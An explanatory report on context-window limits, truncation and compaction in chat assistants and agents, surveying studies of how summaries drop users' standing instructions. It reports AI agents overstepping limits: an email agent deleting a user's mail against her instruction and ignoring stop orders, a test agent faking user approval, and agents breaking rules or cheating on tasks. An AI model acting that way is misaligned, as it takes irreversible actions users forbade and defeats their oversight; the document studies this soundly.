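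Because the input limit depends on the model, changing models can drop a message from the input and later restore it. A Plus user might have a conversation of 100,000 tokens. By the June figures, a reasoning model the user selects manually can read all of it, since its input limit is 128,000 tokens. If the user changes to Instant, which has a 32,000-token window, at least two thirds of the conversation no longer fits. Changing back would restore the missing part if ChatGPT builds each input from the full transcript. ChatGPT can also change models automatically, such as when a user reaches a usage limit, so the user may not connect the missing messages with the change of model.

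The limits are much higher through the API, where OpenAI lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for GPT-5.4. If a researcher sends a long ChatGPT conversation to the API to see whether the model repeats a mistake, the model may therefore receive messages that it didn't have in the app.

The size of the context window in Google's Gemini app also depends on the user's plan. In April 2026, Google listed 32,000 tokens for users without a paid plan, 128,000 for Google AI Plus, and one million for Pro and Ultra. Google warns that beyond the limit, Gemini may give responses that "don't take into account all the content provided". Truncation would have this effect, but so would other ways of shortening the input.

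Some paying users believe the working limit is much lower. Android Authority's *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to*, from June 2026, quotes one who put it at about 16,000 tokens, or 25 to 30 messages, even though the app could accept a very large file at the start of a chat. Others reported that AI Studio, Google's site for developers, provided the full window. Google had not replied when the article came out. A few complaints can't establish that messages were dropped, because models also overlook things that are in their input. Telling dropped messages from overlooked ones would require planting facts at known points in a chat and checking which ones the model can still repeat.

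### Clearing tool results and old reasoning

Much of the model input in an agent is material such as file contents, search results and the model's own reasoning. A harness can save space by clearing some of this material while keeping every message between the user and the assistant.

The Claude API can remove earlier content through context editing, a beta feature that Anthropic documented in late 2025. If a developer turns on clearing for tool results, the API removes the oldest ones when the input passes 100,000 tokens. By default, it keeps the three most recent and replaces the others with placeholder text, which shows the model that something was removed. Developers can exempt the results of particular tools. They can also set a minimum amount to clear, so that the API doesn't discard cached work to save only a few hundred tokens.

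The API had a stricter default for reasoning at that time. It kept only the reasoning from the last assistant turn unless the developer chose otherwise. The model could still read an answer it had given ten turns earlier, but not the reasoning behind it.

These edits happen on Anthropic's servers, after the developer's program has sent the full history. The API's reply includes a report of each edit. Anthropic's example report shows eight tool results cleared, which removed 50,000 tokens. A developer who stores these reports can work out later what the model was missing. The person chatting with the product normally sees neither the edit nor the report.

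### The Claude Code incident of 2026

Clearing reasoning went wrong in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the spring of 2026. For weeks, users complained that Claude had become worse. It repeated itself, seemed to forget what it was doing and made odd choices of tools. Some also reached their usage limits sooner than expected. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced the complaints to three changes in its software:

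| Dates in 2026 | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Claude Code felt less intelligent to users |
| 26 March to 10 April | Old reasoning cleared from sessions idle for over an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd tool choices |
| 16 to 20 April | New system prompt instruction to keep replies short | A 3% drop on one coding evaluation |

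Anthropic made the second change so that users could resume old sessions faster and at lower cost. The cache discards stored work after a period of inactivity, so when someone returned to an old session, the API had to process the whole input again at full price. InfoQ (2026) reported an extreme case described by Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which a user with 900,000 tokens of context who took an hour's break would spend a large part of their usage allowance on the next message. Anthropic decided to remove the old reasoning once, when the user came back, and then return to sending the full reasoning history.

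A bug made the harness repeat the clearing on every later turn. After one long break, each request made the API keep only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, Claude lost the reasoning from the current turn as well. It could still read its edits and commands but not the reasons for them. For example, it might have left a function alone because another program depended on it, then changed it two turns later. The repeated clearing also invalidated the cache on every request, which Anthropic believes is why users reached their usage limits early.

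Many users thought that Claude had got worse. Anthropic insists that it never degrades its models on purpose, presumably because some people had accused it of doing so. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were justified but that the fault lay in the harness, not the models. This conclusion rests on Anthropic's own account, but in it Anthropic admits to three mistakes, gives dates and version numbers, and describes a bug that would produce the symptoms people reported.

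Anthropic had trouble finding the bug even with full access to its code and servers. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Neither staff use nor internal tests reproduced the problems at first. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions, and the company needed more than a week to confirm the cause. When it later had two of its models review the faulty code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug if given all the relevant code, and Claude Opus 4.6 did not.

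A user would have had even less evidence of the removal. An hour's absence triggered it, and the text of a conversation doesn't show such gaps. Because the harness had removed only reasoning, Claude could still have quoted the user's first message correctly, so a simple memory test would not have revealed the problem.

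## How earlier turns are replaced with a summary

Compaction replaces the start of a long conversation with a summary, whereas truncation removes it without one. A language model, often the same one that answers the user, writes the summary. That model and its summarization prompt make up the compactor.

### One compaction, step by step

Anthropic's *Compaction*, a developer guide from May 2026, describes how the Claude API does this. Other products follow much the same steps:

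1. The harness counts the tokens in the conversation and finds that they have passed a threshold.
2. It sends the conversation to the compactor with a prompt that asks for a summary.
3. The compactor writes the summary.
4. The harness builds a new model input from the system prompt, the summary and, in some products, the last few messages word for word.
5. The model writes its next reply from this input. On later turns, the harness keeps sending the summary instead of the messages it covers.

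What the summary keeps depends heavily on the prompt in step 2. Under Anthropic's default prompt, the summary should include "anything that would be helpful, including the state, next steps, learnings etc." This prompt is written for a model with a task to finish, and it doesn't mention the user's preferences or standing instructions. If the user's first message included "don't send any emails until I tell you to", the model will still have that instruction only if the summary includes it.

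Navid (2025), in *Automatic context compaction*, a tutorial for developers who use Claude, gives a longer prompt for a summary that includes any constraints the user specified, the user's style preferences and promises made to the user. Navid tried it on a short chat in which the user asks three questions about decorators, a feature of Python. The compactor wrote that the user seemed to be a learner. It also listed the Markdown headers and closing summaries in earlier replies as style to preserve, although the user had asked for neither.

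Navid's program then puts the summary in a message with the user role and discards everything else. This replaces the model's three examples of its own style with a written description of that style, in a message that appears to come from the user. The change might make the style more fixed. Compaction might also interrupt persona drift, since it removes most of the text whose style the model was continuing.

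### When compaction starts

Let L be the size of the context window, |H| the number of tokens in the history, and α a fraction that the company, the developer or the user chooses. Compaction starts when

|H| ≥ αL.

The harness then replaces H with C(H), the compactor's summary of it, so the model input changes from A(H, z) to A(C(H), z). The user's screen still shows H.

The fraction α must be less than 1 because the compactor is a model with its own context window. If the summarising prompt takes p tokens and the summary s tokens, then |H| + p + s must be no more than L, so α can be at most 1 − (p + s)/L. Beyond that point it is too late to compact, and xAI's *Advanced API Usage* states that compaction "cannot rescue a request that is already over the limit".

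Many products compact much earlier than they have to. *Compaction*, the UK AI Security Institute's guide to its testing tool, gives a default α of 0.9. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, Claude Sonnet 5 has a window of one million tokens but compacts at 500,000, so α is 0.5. The default trigger in the Claude API is 150,000 tokens, which is three quarters of a 200,000-token window but only 15% of a million-token one. Anthropic's reason is that replies get worse as a conversation grows. A summary may therefore have replaced a conversation's early messages even when the window has plenty of room left.

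### Summaries of summaries

After compaction, the conversation grows until it reaches the threshold αL again. If compaction leaves s tokens of history and each exchange adds k tokens, the next compaction comes about (αL − s)/k exchanges later. With a threshold of 96,000 tokens, exchanges of 600 tokens and a compacted history of 6,000 tokens, the first compaction comes after 160 exchanges and later ones come every 150.

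The second compaction works from the first summary and the messages that followed it. Writing H₁, H₂ and so on for the stretches of conversation between compactions, the successive summaries are

S₁ = C(H₁), S₂ = C(S₁, H₂), …, Sₙ = C(Sₙ₋₁, Hₙ).

By the fifth summary, anything left from the opening messages has been summarized five times. If the second summary omits a detail or gets it wrong, the original messages are not available to correct the error when the third is written.

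A harness could avoid this by summarising the full stored history every time, but that would be slow and expensive. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) calculates that, in a coding session of 800,000 tokens, writing a new 100,000-token summary for every query with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes each time. The agents the paper surveys, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, all build each summary on the last. Codex warns users that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate".

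Navid's tutorial illustrates this loss. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 works through five customer-support tickets, and the program compacts the conversation whenever a turn's input passes 5,000 tokens, a threshold set low for the demonstration. The first summary includes the tracking number that one customer had reported as invalid and notes that another customer received a "Yellow Widget Lite" instead of a "Green Device Max". The second summary omits the tracking number and a refund policy that the agent had looked up, and it shortens the other complaint to "wrong item received".

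The agent finished all five tickets without needing those details again, though they would matter if one of the first two customers came back. Navid concludes that compaction preserved the quality of the work while cutting total token use by 34%. But the comparison is between one run with compaction and one without, on different tickets, so neither finding is very firm.

As a rough model, if a detail has a 90% chance of surviving each compaction and the chances are independent, it has a 59% chance of surviving five. The chances probably aren't independent, because once an instruction is in a short list of the user's constraints, the next compactor will probably copy it, whereas a closed ticket's tracking number seems less relevant each time. The details most at risk are about matters that seem finished but later need more work.

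### Automatic context management in Claude.ai

Anthropic brought compaction to its chat apps on 24 November 2025 (MacRumors, *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 4.5 With Improved Coding and Agent Capabilities*, 2025). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* said long conversations would "no longer hit a wall".

Anthropic calls this feature automatic context management. It is available to users on paid plans who have turned on code execution, which lets Claude run programs and work with files. A paying user with code execution off could therefore reach the length limit in a chat that would be summarized if it were on, though the setting seems unrelated to either outcome. Even with code execution on, a very large first message can hit the limit.

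Anthropic does not give an exact value of α for the app, and says only that Claude summarises earlier messages when a conversation approaches the context window's limit. That limit is 200,000 tokens for the older models, 500,000 for some others, such as Claude Opus 4.8, and higher for the newest. At 600 tokens per exchange, a chat would need more than 300 exchanges to fill even the smallest of these windows, so compaction is unlikely to explain a change at the fortieth message of an ordinary typed chat. It could plausibly explain one if the user has uploaded long documents or Claude has been searching the web.

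Anthropic says users may "occasionally notice" that Claude is "organizing its thoughts" while the app compacts a conversation. The time this notice appears is worth recording. Because users may see it only occasionally, its absence is weak evidence that no compaction took place.

According to Anthropic, Claude can still refer to the stored chat after a summary replaces earlier turns. A user's bug report, *Claude Desktop saves full uncompacted conversations to /mnt/transcripts/* (gugosf114, 2026), suggests how this might work. It describes a long session with Opus 4.6 that the app had compacted several times. When the user asked for some earlier passages, Claude found them in a 9,124-line file that held the whole conversation, including Claude's reasoning. The summary at the top of the model's input included a note that this file existed and that Claude's tools could open it. This is one user's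 account, but it fits Anthropic's description and would explain why the feature requires code execution.

A stored transcript helps with questions about the past more than with standing instructions. If the user asks what the first message was, the model can look it up. But if the first message was "don't send any emails until I tell you to" and the summary leaves that out, the model has no particular reason to check the transcript before sending an email. A tester who asks Claude to recall the instruction might get a correct answer from the transcript and wrongly conclude that the instruction had been in the model's input all along.

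Anthropic also disabled compaction on claude.ai for about five hours on 5 February 2026, according to IsDown's *Conversation compaction temporarily disabled on claude.ai* (2026), a copy of the company's incident log. Anthropic had reported another problem with compaction three weeks earlier, according to IsDown's *Compaction is having issues* (2026). Neither log includes the cause or what happened to long chats in the meantime. A user who continued a very long conversation while compaction was disabled in February may have met the old length limit, whereas the same conversation would have been summarized a day later. Anyone who compares long chats from different days therefore needs their dates and times as well as their text.

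### Compaction through the API

Developers have more control than users of the app. Anthropic offers them two kinds of compaction, both in beta. With threshold compaction, the developer sets a threshold of at least 50,000 input tokens, and the API compacts the conversation during the request that reaches it. With on-demand compaction, the developer chooses when their program requests a summary, and the program then puts it at the start of the history. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends on-demand compaction wherever it is available.

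Threshold and on-demand compaction can leave the model with different inputs. In threshold compaction, the API by default drops everything before the summary. This appears to include the user's newest message, so the model would have only a summary of the question it is answering. To prevent this, a developer can have the API pause after writing the summary and then reinsert the latest messages word for word. However, on models that check whether their stored reasoning still follows the same text, the reinserted messages lose their reasoning. On-demand compaction can keep both the recent turns and their reasoning. The difference could matter, since the Claude Code bug of 2026 caused forgetfulness and odd choices by removing only the reasoning.

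On-demand compaction can also run while the conversation continues. The program might request a summary at turn 80 and swap it in at turn 83. An investigator who knew the threshold and looked for a change in behaviour at turn 80 would be three turns too early.

A developer can write a custom summarising prompt for either kind, but it completely replaces the default. One of Anthropic's examples is "Focus on preserving code snippets, variable names, and technical decisions." With that prompt, the compactor has no instruction to record next steps.

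Anthropic returns the summary as ordinary text, so a developer can read it and see what is missing. OpenAI's Responses API instead returns an encrypted item that carries forward "key prior state and reasoning" and that OpenAI describes as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". Developers can set a threshold, request compaction on the spot, or send the history to a separate endpoint, which may return some of the original items alongside the encrypted one. In each case, they can find out what the encrypted item contains only by asking the model questions and judging from its answers.

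Compaction can also change a model's settings. OpenAI lets developers adjust the reasoning effort partway through a conversation. When compaction starts at a threshold, the API restates the latest setting after the encrypted item. When the developer requests compaction explicitly, the developer has to send the setting again. In OpenAI's example, the request specifies low effort and a later update raises it to high. A developer who forgot to repeat the update would get low-effort replies from then on. The model would seem careless, and the summary would appear to be the cause even if it had preserved everything that mattered. An explicit request also drops the definitions of any tools the developer added during the conversation.

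### A summary that users can edit

Dartmouth College's chat service shows users nearly everything about compaction that the Claude app hides. *Chat Compaction*, from Dartmouth, explains that the feature is off until the user enables it and chooses a threshold. With a 128,000-token model and a setting of 75%, compaction starts at 96,000 tokens. Users can also press a button to compact immediately.

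The app then sends the summary with the next request, along with the most recent messages unchanged. If the user has turned on an overlay, the app greys out the summarized messages and draws a divider below them. Clicking the divider opens the summary, which the user can correct, save or copy into a new chat.

If the assistant stops following an instruction after compaction, the user can therefore check whether the instruction is in the summary. If it isn't, the user can add it and see whether the old behaviour returns. In most hosted assistants, users can only guess whether the summary includes the instruction, and they can't add it themselves. Some gaps remain even here, since token counts can be estimates and a failed compaction leaves the full history in place.

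| Product | What starts compaction | Who can read the summary | Are recent messages kept word for word? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude app | The conversation nears the window's limit | Not documented | Not documented |
| Claude API, threshold | Input reaches the developer's threshold (150,000 tokens by default) | The developer | Only if the developer reinserts them |
| Claude API, on demand | A request from the developer's program | The developer | If the developer chooses |
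| OpenAI Responses API | The developer's threshold or request | No one outside OpenAI | The separate endpoint may keep some items |
| Dartmouth Chat | The user's threshold or a button | The user, who can also edit it | Yes |

### How short a summary can be

Tirmazi and colleagues set out to separate the losses caused by a poor summary from those that are unavoidable at a given length. They treat compaction as a game in which an adversary chooses a set of items, such as facts or instructions from a conversation. The compactor writes a message of at most B bits before seeing the question, which the model must then answer from the message alone.

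The main theorem of Tirmazi and colleagues connects this game to an older problem in computer science. Alice has some data, Bob has a question about it, and Alice may send Bob one message without knowing the question. The problem's one-way communication complexity is the length of the shortest message that lets Bob answer with an error of at most ε. They prove that the smallest workable summary has exactly this length. The proof is short because the compactor does the same job as Alice, and the model that reads the summary does the same job as Bob. The theorem is useful because decades of results about the older problem now apply to summaries.

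Some of those results are discouraging. Suppose an agent has recorded which software packages a project uses, and the user may later supply a list of packages with known security flaws and ask whether the project uses any of them. If the list could include any packages, a summary has to be about as long as the original record to reliably give the right answer, no matter which prompt or model produces it.

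Another theorem compares summarising with selecting, which means keeping some items and dropping the rest, as truncation does. The task is to identify which of n possible items came up in the conversation, where each item takes log₂ n bits to write down. A summary can record the answer perfectly in n bits, with one yes or no for each item. A method that only keeps or drops whole items needs n log₂ n bits, which is ten times as much for 1,024 items. So on some questions, compaction can do far better than truncation with the same space.

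The theorem assumes that the question doesn't depend on what the compactor wrote, so it doesn't cover a user who reads the summary and asks about whatever is missing, as Dartmouth's users could. The results also cover only a single compaction. Tirmazi and colleagues leave repeated compaction as an open problem, though they point out that each further round can only discard more. The limit also assumes that the model has no other source, so a model would get around it by opening a stored transcript like the one in Claude.ai.

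They also tested Anthropic's threshold compaction with Claude Opus 4.8. They put 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, into a conversation and told the compactor that every later question would ask whether a given address was on the list. After compaction, they asked 200 such questions, half about addresses on the list. In three runs, the model got 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% wrong, no better than random guessing. With the whole list still in its input, it got 2% wrong.

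Each summary was only about 14,000 bits, or roughly 1,800 characters. At that length, even a perfect method would get about a quarter of the answers wrong, and a Bloom filter, a standard data structure for checking whether something belongs to a set, would get about a third wrong. So some of the error came from the summaries' short length, and the rest from how the compactor used the space. It mostly wrote general descriptions of the list, such as the kinds of scam sites it contained, and statements that it couldn't store the addresses.

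The compactor also wrote advice on how to guess. The model wrongly answered yes to 4% of the addresses that weren't on the list in one run, and to 48% in another. Each run used a different sample of addresses, so the summaries may not account for the whole difference. But a summary can evidently pass on a policy for answering as well as facts, and the user of a hosted chat would see only that the assistant had become more inclined to say yes.

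Summaries of this length were too short to hold 15,000 web addresses, but each could easily fit an instruction not to send emails, which takes about ten words. If a compactor drops such an instruction, lack of space is probably not the reason.

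## What summaries leave out

In February 2026, a compactor apparently dropped an instruction of this kind. Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can read and delete email. She first tried it on a small "toy" inbox, where it worked well, so she gave it her real one (Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*). She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to."

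In a post that Willison quotes, Yue says the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which "lost my original instruction". The agent started deleting emails, and between 6:01 and 6:03 pm she told it three times to stop while it ran commands to clear out everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its keep list. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

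Yue's own account is the evidence that compaction caused the incident, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes the explanation to her. Compaction would also explain only the first half of the incident, because the summary that lost her first instruction can't have removed the orders to stop that she gave after the deletions began.

### The inbox experiment

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the first half in *Lost in Context Compaction*. (This is not the Wang team that compared apps with APIs.) The paper calls an instruction like Yue's a side constraint, meaning a user's standing instruction about how to do a task. Removing it leaves the goal unchanged but changes which behaviour is acceptable. It applies until the user changes or withdraws it, or until its scope ends.

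The team filled a mailbox with 460 emails (about 157,000 tokens), most of them from the archive of the energy company Enron. They gave the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b tools for listing, reading and deleting mail. The delete tool required no approval, so the user's instruction was the only safeguard against a deletion. In the first message, the user asked the agent to go through the whole inbox and suggest deletions, and added, "don't act until I tell you to". After that, a script playing the user only asked it to keep going.

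When the input passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it once, using OpenClaw's summarising prompt. The team took 20 conversations to this point and continued each one five times, using a different phrase each time, such as "Continue" or "Go on". The agent had not deleted anything before compaction in any of these 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them.

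The summary had lost the constraint in 28 of those 30 sessions with deletions. According to the published counts for all 100 sessions, the agent deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary kept the constraint, and in 28 of the 75 (37%) where it didn't. Deletion was therefore more than four times as likely when the constraint was lost, although most of those sessions still had no deletions. These percentages are rough because the sessions share only 20 summaries, and just five of those kept the constraint.

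The team then repeated the 100 continuations with the constraint added to the user's first message after compaction. The agent still deleted emails in 13 of them. In one session it wrote something resembling the user's approval and then acted on it. In another it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, and eventually removed eight emails.

One likely reason is that a summary can change the task as well as drop the constraint. In the session that Wang and colleagues show in full, the user had asked for suggestions, but the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. Restating the constraint does not correct that description.

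### Retention and compliance

To measure the problem more widely, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 side constraints. Some limit what the assistant may do or reveal, and others cover how it should work, which of several equally good options it should choose, or what its replies should look like. The team inserted them one at a time into long histories, compacted each history and checked what was left. The histories came from ordinary ChatGPT conversations, agents using tools and web research. With 50 histories of each kind, the team tested most compactors on 750 cases per kind. The constraint usually appeared in the first user message and began "For the rest of this session".

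Retention is the share of summaries that still state the constraint as an instruction, in any wording. GPT-5.4 labelled the summaries for this, and a person who labelled 50 of them without seeing the model's labels agreed on all 50.

On average, the compactors retained 17% of the constraints. But the average covers eight very different compactors:

| Compactor | Agents using tools | Web research | Ordinary chat |
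|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes individual tokens | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic's default prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic's default prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's default prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's default prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
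| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

GPT-5.4-mini averages 50%, and without it the overall average would fall from 17% to 6%. Its test was also harder, because its histories were 220,000 tokens long and the others' were 100,000. The 17% average is therefore a poor guide to what any particular product will do.

OpenClaw's prompt includes a heading for any constraints and preferences the user mentioned. With GPT-5.4-mini, the prompt worked almost perfectly on web research but failed on ordinary chat. The team built each chat history by joining about 128 separate conversations on related topics, which may partly explain the failure. A compactor might treat a rule from the first conversation as part of a finished task, even though the rule includes the words "for the rest of this session".

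Stitching can't be the whole explanation, because the 100,000-token web research histories were single, unbroken runs. The team also collected 126 constraints that people had written in real GitHub issues, along with the records of coding agents working on those issues. None of the compactors tested retained more than 28.6% of these constraints.

Retention describes the text of the summary. Compliance is the share of cases in which the model then behaves as the constraint requires. For the rule "show me what you're about to do and wait for my go-ahead", the test asks the model to email Sarah and offers it two responses, one that shows the user a draft and waits for approval and one that sends the email. A model may pick the first out of habit, without ever having seen the rule, so the raw score flatters the compactor. Effective retention corrects for this:

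ER = (c_comp − c_full) / (c_ub − c_full).

Here c_comp is compliance after compaction, and c_full is compliance when the model reads the full history without the constraint. The upper bound, c_ub, is compliance when the constraint comes directly after the summary. A value of 1 means the constraint has kept all its effect on behaviour, and 0 means it has kept none.

For gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's prompt, on the histories of agents using tools, the three figures were 60.7%, 46.1% and 98.4%:

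ER = (60.7 − 46.1) / (98.4 − 46.1) = 14.6 / 52.3 ≈ 0.28.

So the constraint appeared in 36% of the summaries and kept 28% of its possible effect.

When the model read the whole uncompacted history, with the constraint still in the first message, compliance was only 65.1%, or about 0.36 on the same scale. The constraint had lost most of its influence before any compaction, presumably because 100,000 tokens of other text followed it. When Qwen3-30B-A3B answered the questions, compaction raised compliance from 45.7% to 59.8%. A weaker model may follow a rule better when a short summary includes it close to the question than when it appears only in the original message, far back in the history.

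Multiple-choice questions may understate the damage, however. For six of the constraints, the team let gpt-oss-120b write its own reply or call a tool. The model complied in 73.4% of cases when it had the full history and the constraint. After compaction with Anthropic's prompt, it complied in 31.8%, close to the 27.8% when it had never received the constraint.

### Early instructions are the most exposed

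Summaries are much more likely to retain constraints that appear later in the history. With gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's prompt, again on the tool-using histories, summaries retained 36% of constraints from the first user message, 57% from the middle one and 80% from the last. Wang and colleagues attribute this to distance from the request for a summary, which comes at the end. When they halved the histories to 50,000 tokens, retention from the first message rose to 59%, while retention from the last barely changed.

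Labeling a constraint as important helps a little. With the same compactor, putting "This is an important constraint" in front of an otherwise plain instruction raised retention from 24% to 38%. Repeating a constraint in different messages also helps, mainly over the first ten repetitions, but few users would repeat themselves that often. They tend to set the ground rules once, at the start, where instructions are least likely to make it into a summary.

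### Who writes the summary

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested rules that a company might give an office agent, such as never emailing anyone outside the firm or never spending more than $100 without approval. Each episode began with one rule, continued with routine work, and ended with a request that the agent could fulfil only by breaking the rule. A program checked the agent's final action, for example by inspecting the address on an email, so the result doesn't depend on another model's judgement.

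Chen ran nine such tasks three times on each of seven models. The models never broke the rule while it was visible, but they broke it in 30% of episodes after one compaction and in 47% when Chen never gave them the rule. The compacted history therefore prevented only a little over a third as many violations as the visible rule did.

After compaction, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 each reached 59%, compared with 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and zero for GLM-5.1. DeepSeek did worse than it had with no rule at all (37%). Chen attributes this to the summary presenting the pending request as normal business while leaving out the rule against it, much as the summary in the inbox experiment turned suggestions into deletions. But each figure is based on 27 episodes, so the difference between 59% and 37% is only six episodes.

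To find out whether the missing rule was responsible, Chen had three models from different families read 81 of the summaries and took a majority vote on whether each still contained the rule. The agent violated the rule in none of the 18 episodes where the summary kept it, and in 40% of the 63 where the summary dropped it. One of the three judges marked every summary as having dropped the rule, which made it useless. A larger set, which includes runs from Chen's separate attack experiments, gives nearly the same rates, 0% and 38%.

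A split like this could still mislead if harder episodes also produced worse summaries, but a smaller test on GLM-5.1 addresses that objection. GLM never broke the rule when it read a full history of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule in 60% of cases when Chen supplied a summary with the rule removed, and in none when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

GLM's perfect score in the main experiment therefore needs explaining, because GLM evidently does break rules it can't see. Each model in that experiment had written its own summaries, so a good score could mean a careful agent or a careful summariser. Chen separated the two by having each of three models act on summaries written by each of the others. The table shows how often the acting model broke the rule:

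| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

All three models behave well when GLM has written the summary (the GLM row), including DeepSeek, which looked like one of the worst agents in the main experiment. GLM breaks the rule about half the time when either of the other models has written it (the GLM column). Much of the difference between GLM and DeepSeek in the main experiment came from the summaries each had written for itself, but someone who saw only the agents' actions would have concluded that GLM was trustworthy and DeepSeek was reckless.

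The model that writes the summary affects the violation rate more than the model that acts on it, but both matter. Chen's conclusion that violations depend only on the writer therefore goes slightly too far. Violation rates range from 9% to 60% across the three writers, averaged over the acting models, and from 29% to 55% across the three acting models, averaged over the writers. Claude broke the rule far less often than DeepSeek did when both worked from DeepSeek's summaries. Each pairing of writer and acting model had only 15 episodes, so a single violation accounts for 7%.

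The summarising software matters as well as the model, so a model that writes safe summaries in one harness may write unsafe ones in another. When Chen ran GLM with LangMem, a published component for summarising an agent's history, GLM broke the rule in 14 of 20 episodes.

Chen deliberately made the summaries very short, which inflates the overall rate. In a separate test, summaries limited to 300 words kept 88% of the rules, and violations occurred in 7% of episodes. With a 15-word limit, summaries kept 23% of the rules, and violations occurred in 28% of episodes. A hosted assistant does not need to condense a long conversation so severely, but the histories it condenses are also far longer than Chen's.

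The effect of compaction also depends heavily on the kind of rule. Violations rose by 50 points for arbitrary company rules, such as writing only in English, but by 6 points for rules that training already gives most models a reason to follow, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. In a hosted chat, the user's own preferences are mostly arbitrary in this sense. The rule's location also mattered. Compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in a system message that the harness left intact, but it raised violations by 50 points when the rule was a standing instruction from the user.

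### What the agent can read again

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that repeated compaction often doesn't make agents do their work badly, despite how much it loses. They ran agents on three sets of long tasks: replicating research papers, rebuilding a program from its documentation and behaviour, and training small language models. They set compaction to start at various points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens.

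The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens, barely changed with the compaction threshold. GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and twice at the highest, and scored about the same at both. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored about 0.60 on the research papers when compaction started at 260,000 tokens or later, but 0.38 when it started at 160,000. The results on training models were too noisy to support a conclusion.

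The summaries preserved the rules less well than the scores, although the summarising prompt asked for constraints that should persist. The program-rebuilding task had three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary was missing 0.92 of these rules, the tenth 1.93, and the thirtieth 2.65. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about half a missing rule per summary and never lost all three, while GPT-5.3-Codex lost all three in 80% of its summaries.

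Salle and colleagues then studied 44 recorded Claude Code sessions from real work. They had a model pick out 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction. The next summary preserved 81% of them. It lost 6.2% of the statements of what to build, 35.9% of the instructions on how to work (such as pausing for review between phases), and 36.8% of the rules about what to leave alone. A second judge from another company put the overall loss at 24.5% instead of 19%, but found the same broad pattern.

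The team explains that an agent that has forgotten how far it got can check its own code. Claude Code does some of this automatically. According to Anthropic, it re-reads the most recently modified files, up to five, right after compaction. If the user asked for a blue button, the agent can find the button in the code, but an instruction like "check with me before each commit" isn't recorded there, so the agent can't recover it if the summary omits it.

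Files explain why the scores hold up, but not why the summaries favour one kind of instruction, since the judge in the real sessions read only the summaries. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary records what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without a rule about how to do it. This is a guess, but it fits the results of the other two studies. In the inbox experiment the agent retained the task of sorting email, and Chen's agents retained the pending request.

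Summaries preserved 81% of constraints in real sessions and 17% in the tests by Wang and colleagues, but the two studies counted different things. More than a third of the constraints in the real sessions were statements of what to build, and all of them still applied to the work in progress. Wang and colleagues mostly placed a single rule in the first message of a long, unrelated history, and they used smaller models for most of their summaries. For standing instructions about how to behave, a loss of about a third at each compaction is probably a better estimate when the summariser is good, though it rests on only 39 instructions.

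An agent doesn't necessarily break a rule that a summary drops. In the program-rebuilding runs, agents broke a rule in 0.6% of the stretches after a summary that omitted it and 0.3% of those after a summary that included it. In the Claude Code sessions, they violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that came up again and 26 of the 137 preserved ones. Both differences are in the expected direction, but both could easily be due to chance. Half of the constraints dropped in the Claude Code sessions never came up again. Chen's 40% is much higher because every episode ended with a request designed to test the rule, which seldom happens in ordinary work.

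Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule in 12 of the program-rebuilding runs, and in 10 of those it did so before the first compaction. Someone who noticed the cheating only at the end, and knew that the harness had compacted the run several times, might well have wrongly blamed the summaries.

### From agents to chat apps

None of the three studies tested the compactor in Claude.ai or ChatGPT. The Claude Code sessions come closest to a hosted assistant in actual use, but a coding agent has a project full of files, and most chats have none. If those files help an agent recover what a summary omits, a long conversation about a novel or a divorce should fare worse, because nearly everything the user has asked for exists only in the conversation. Claude.ai's stored transcript could make up for some of this if the model opens it.

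The ordinary chats that Wang and colleagues stitched together resemble such conversations most, and most compactors had their lowest retention on them. The test included the default prompt that Anthropic publishes for its API, but models from other companies wrote the summaries. The Claude app may use a different prompt, and it certainly has stronger models available. The effect probably has the same direction in chat apps but different percentages.

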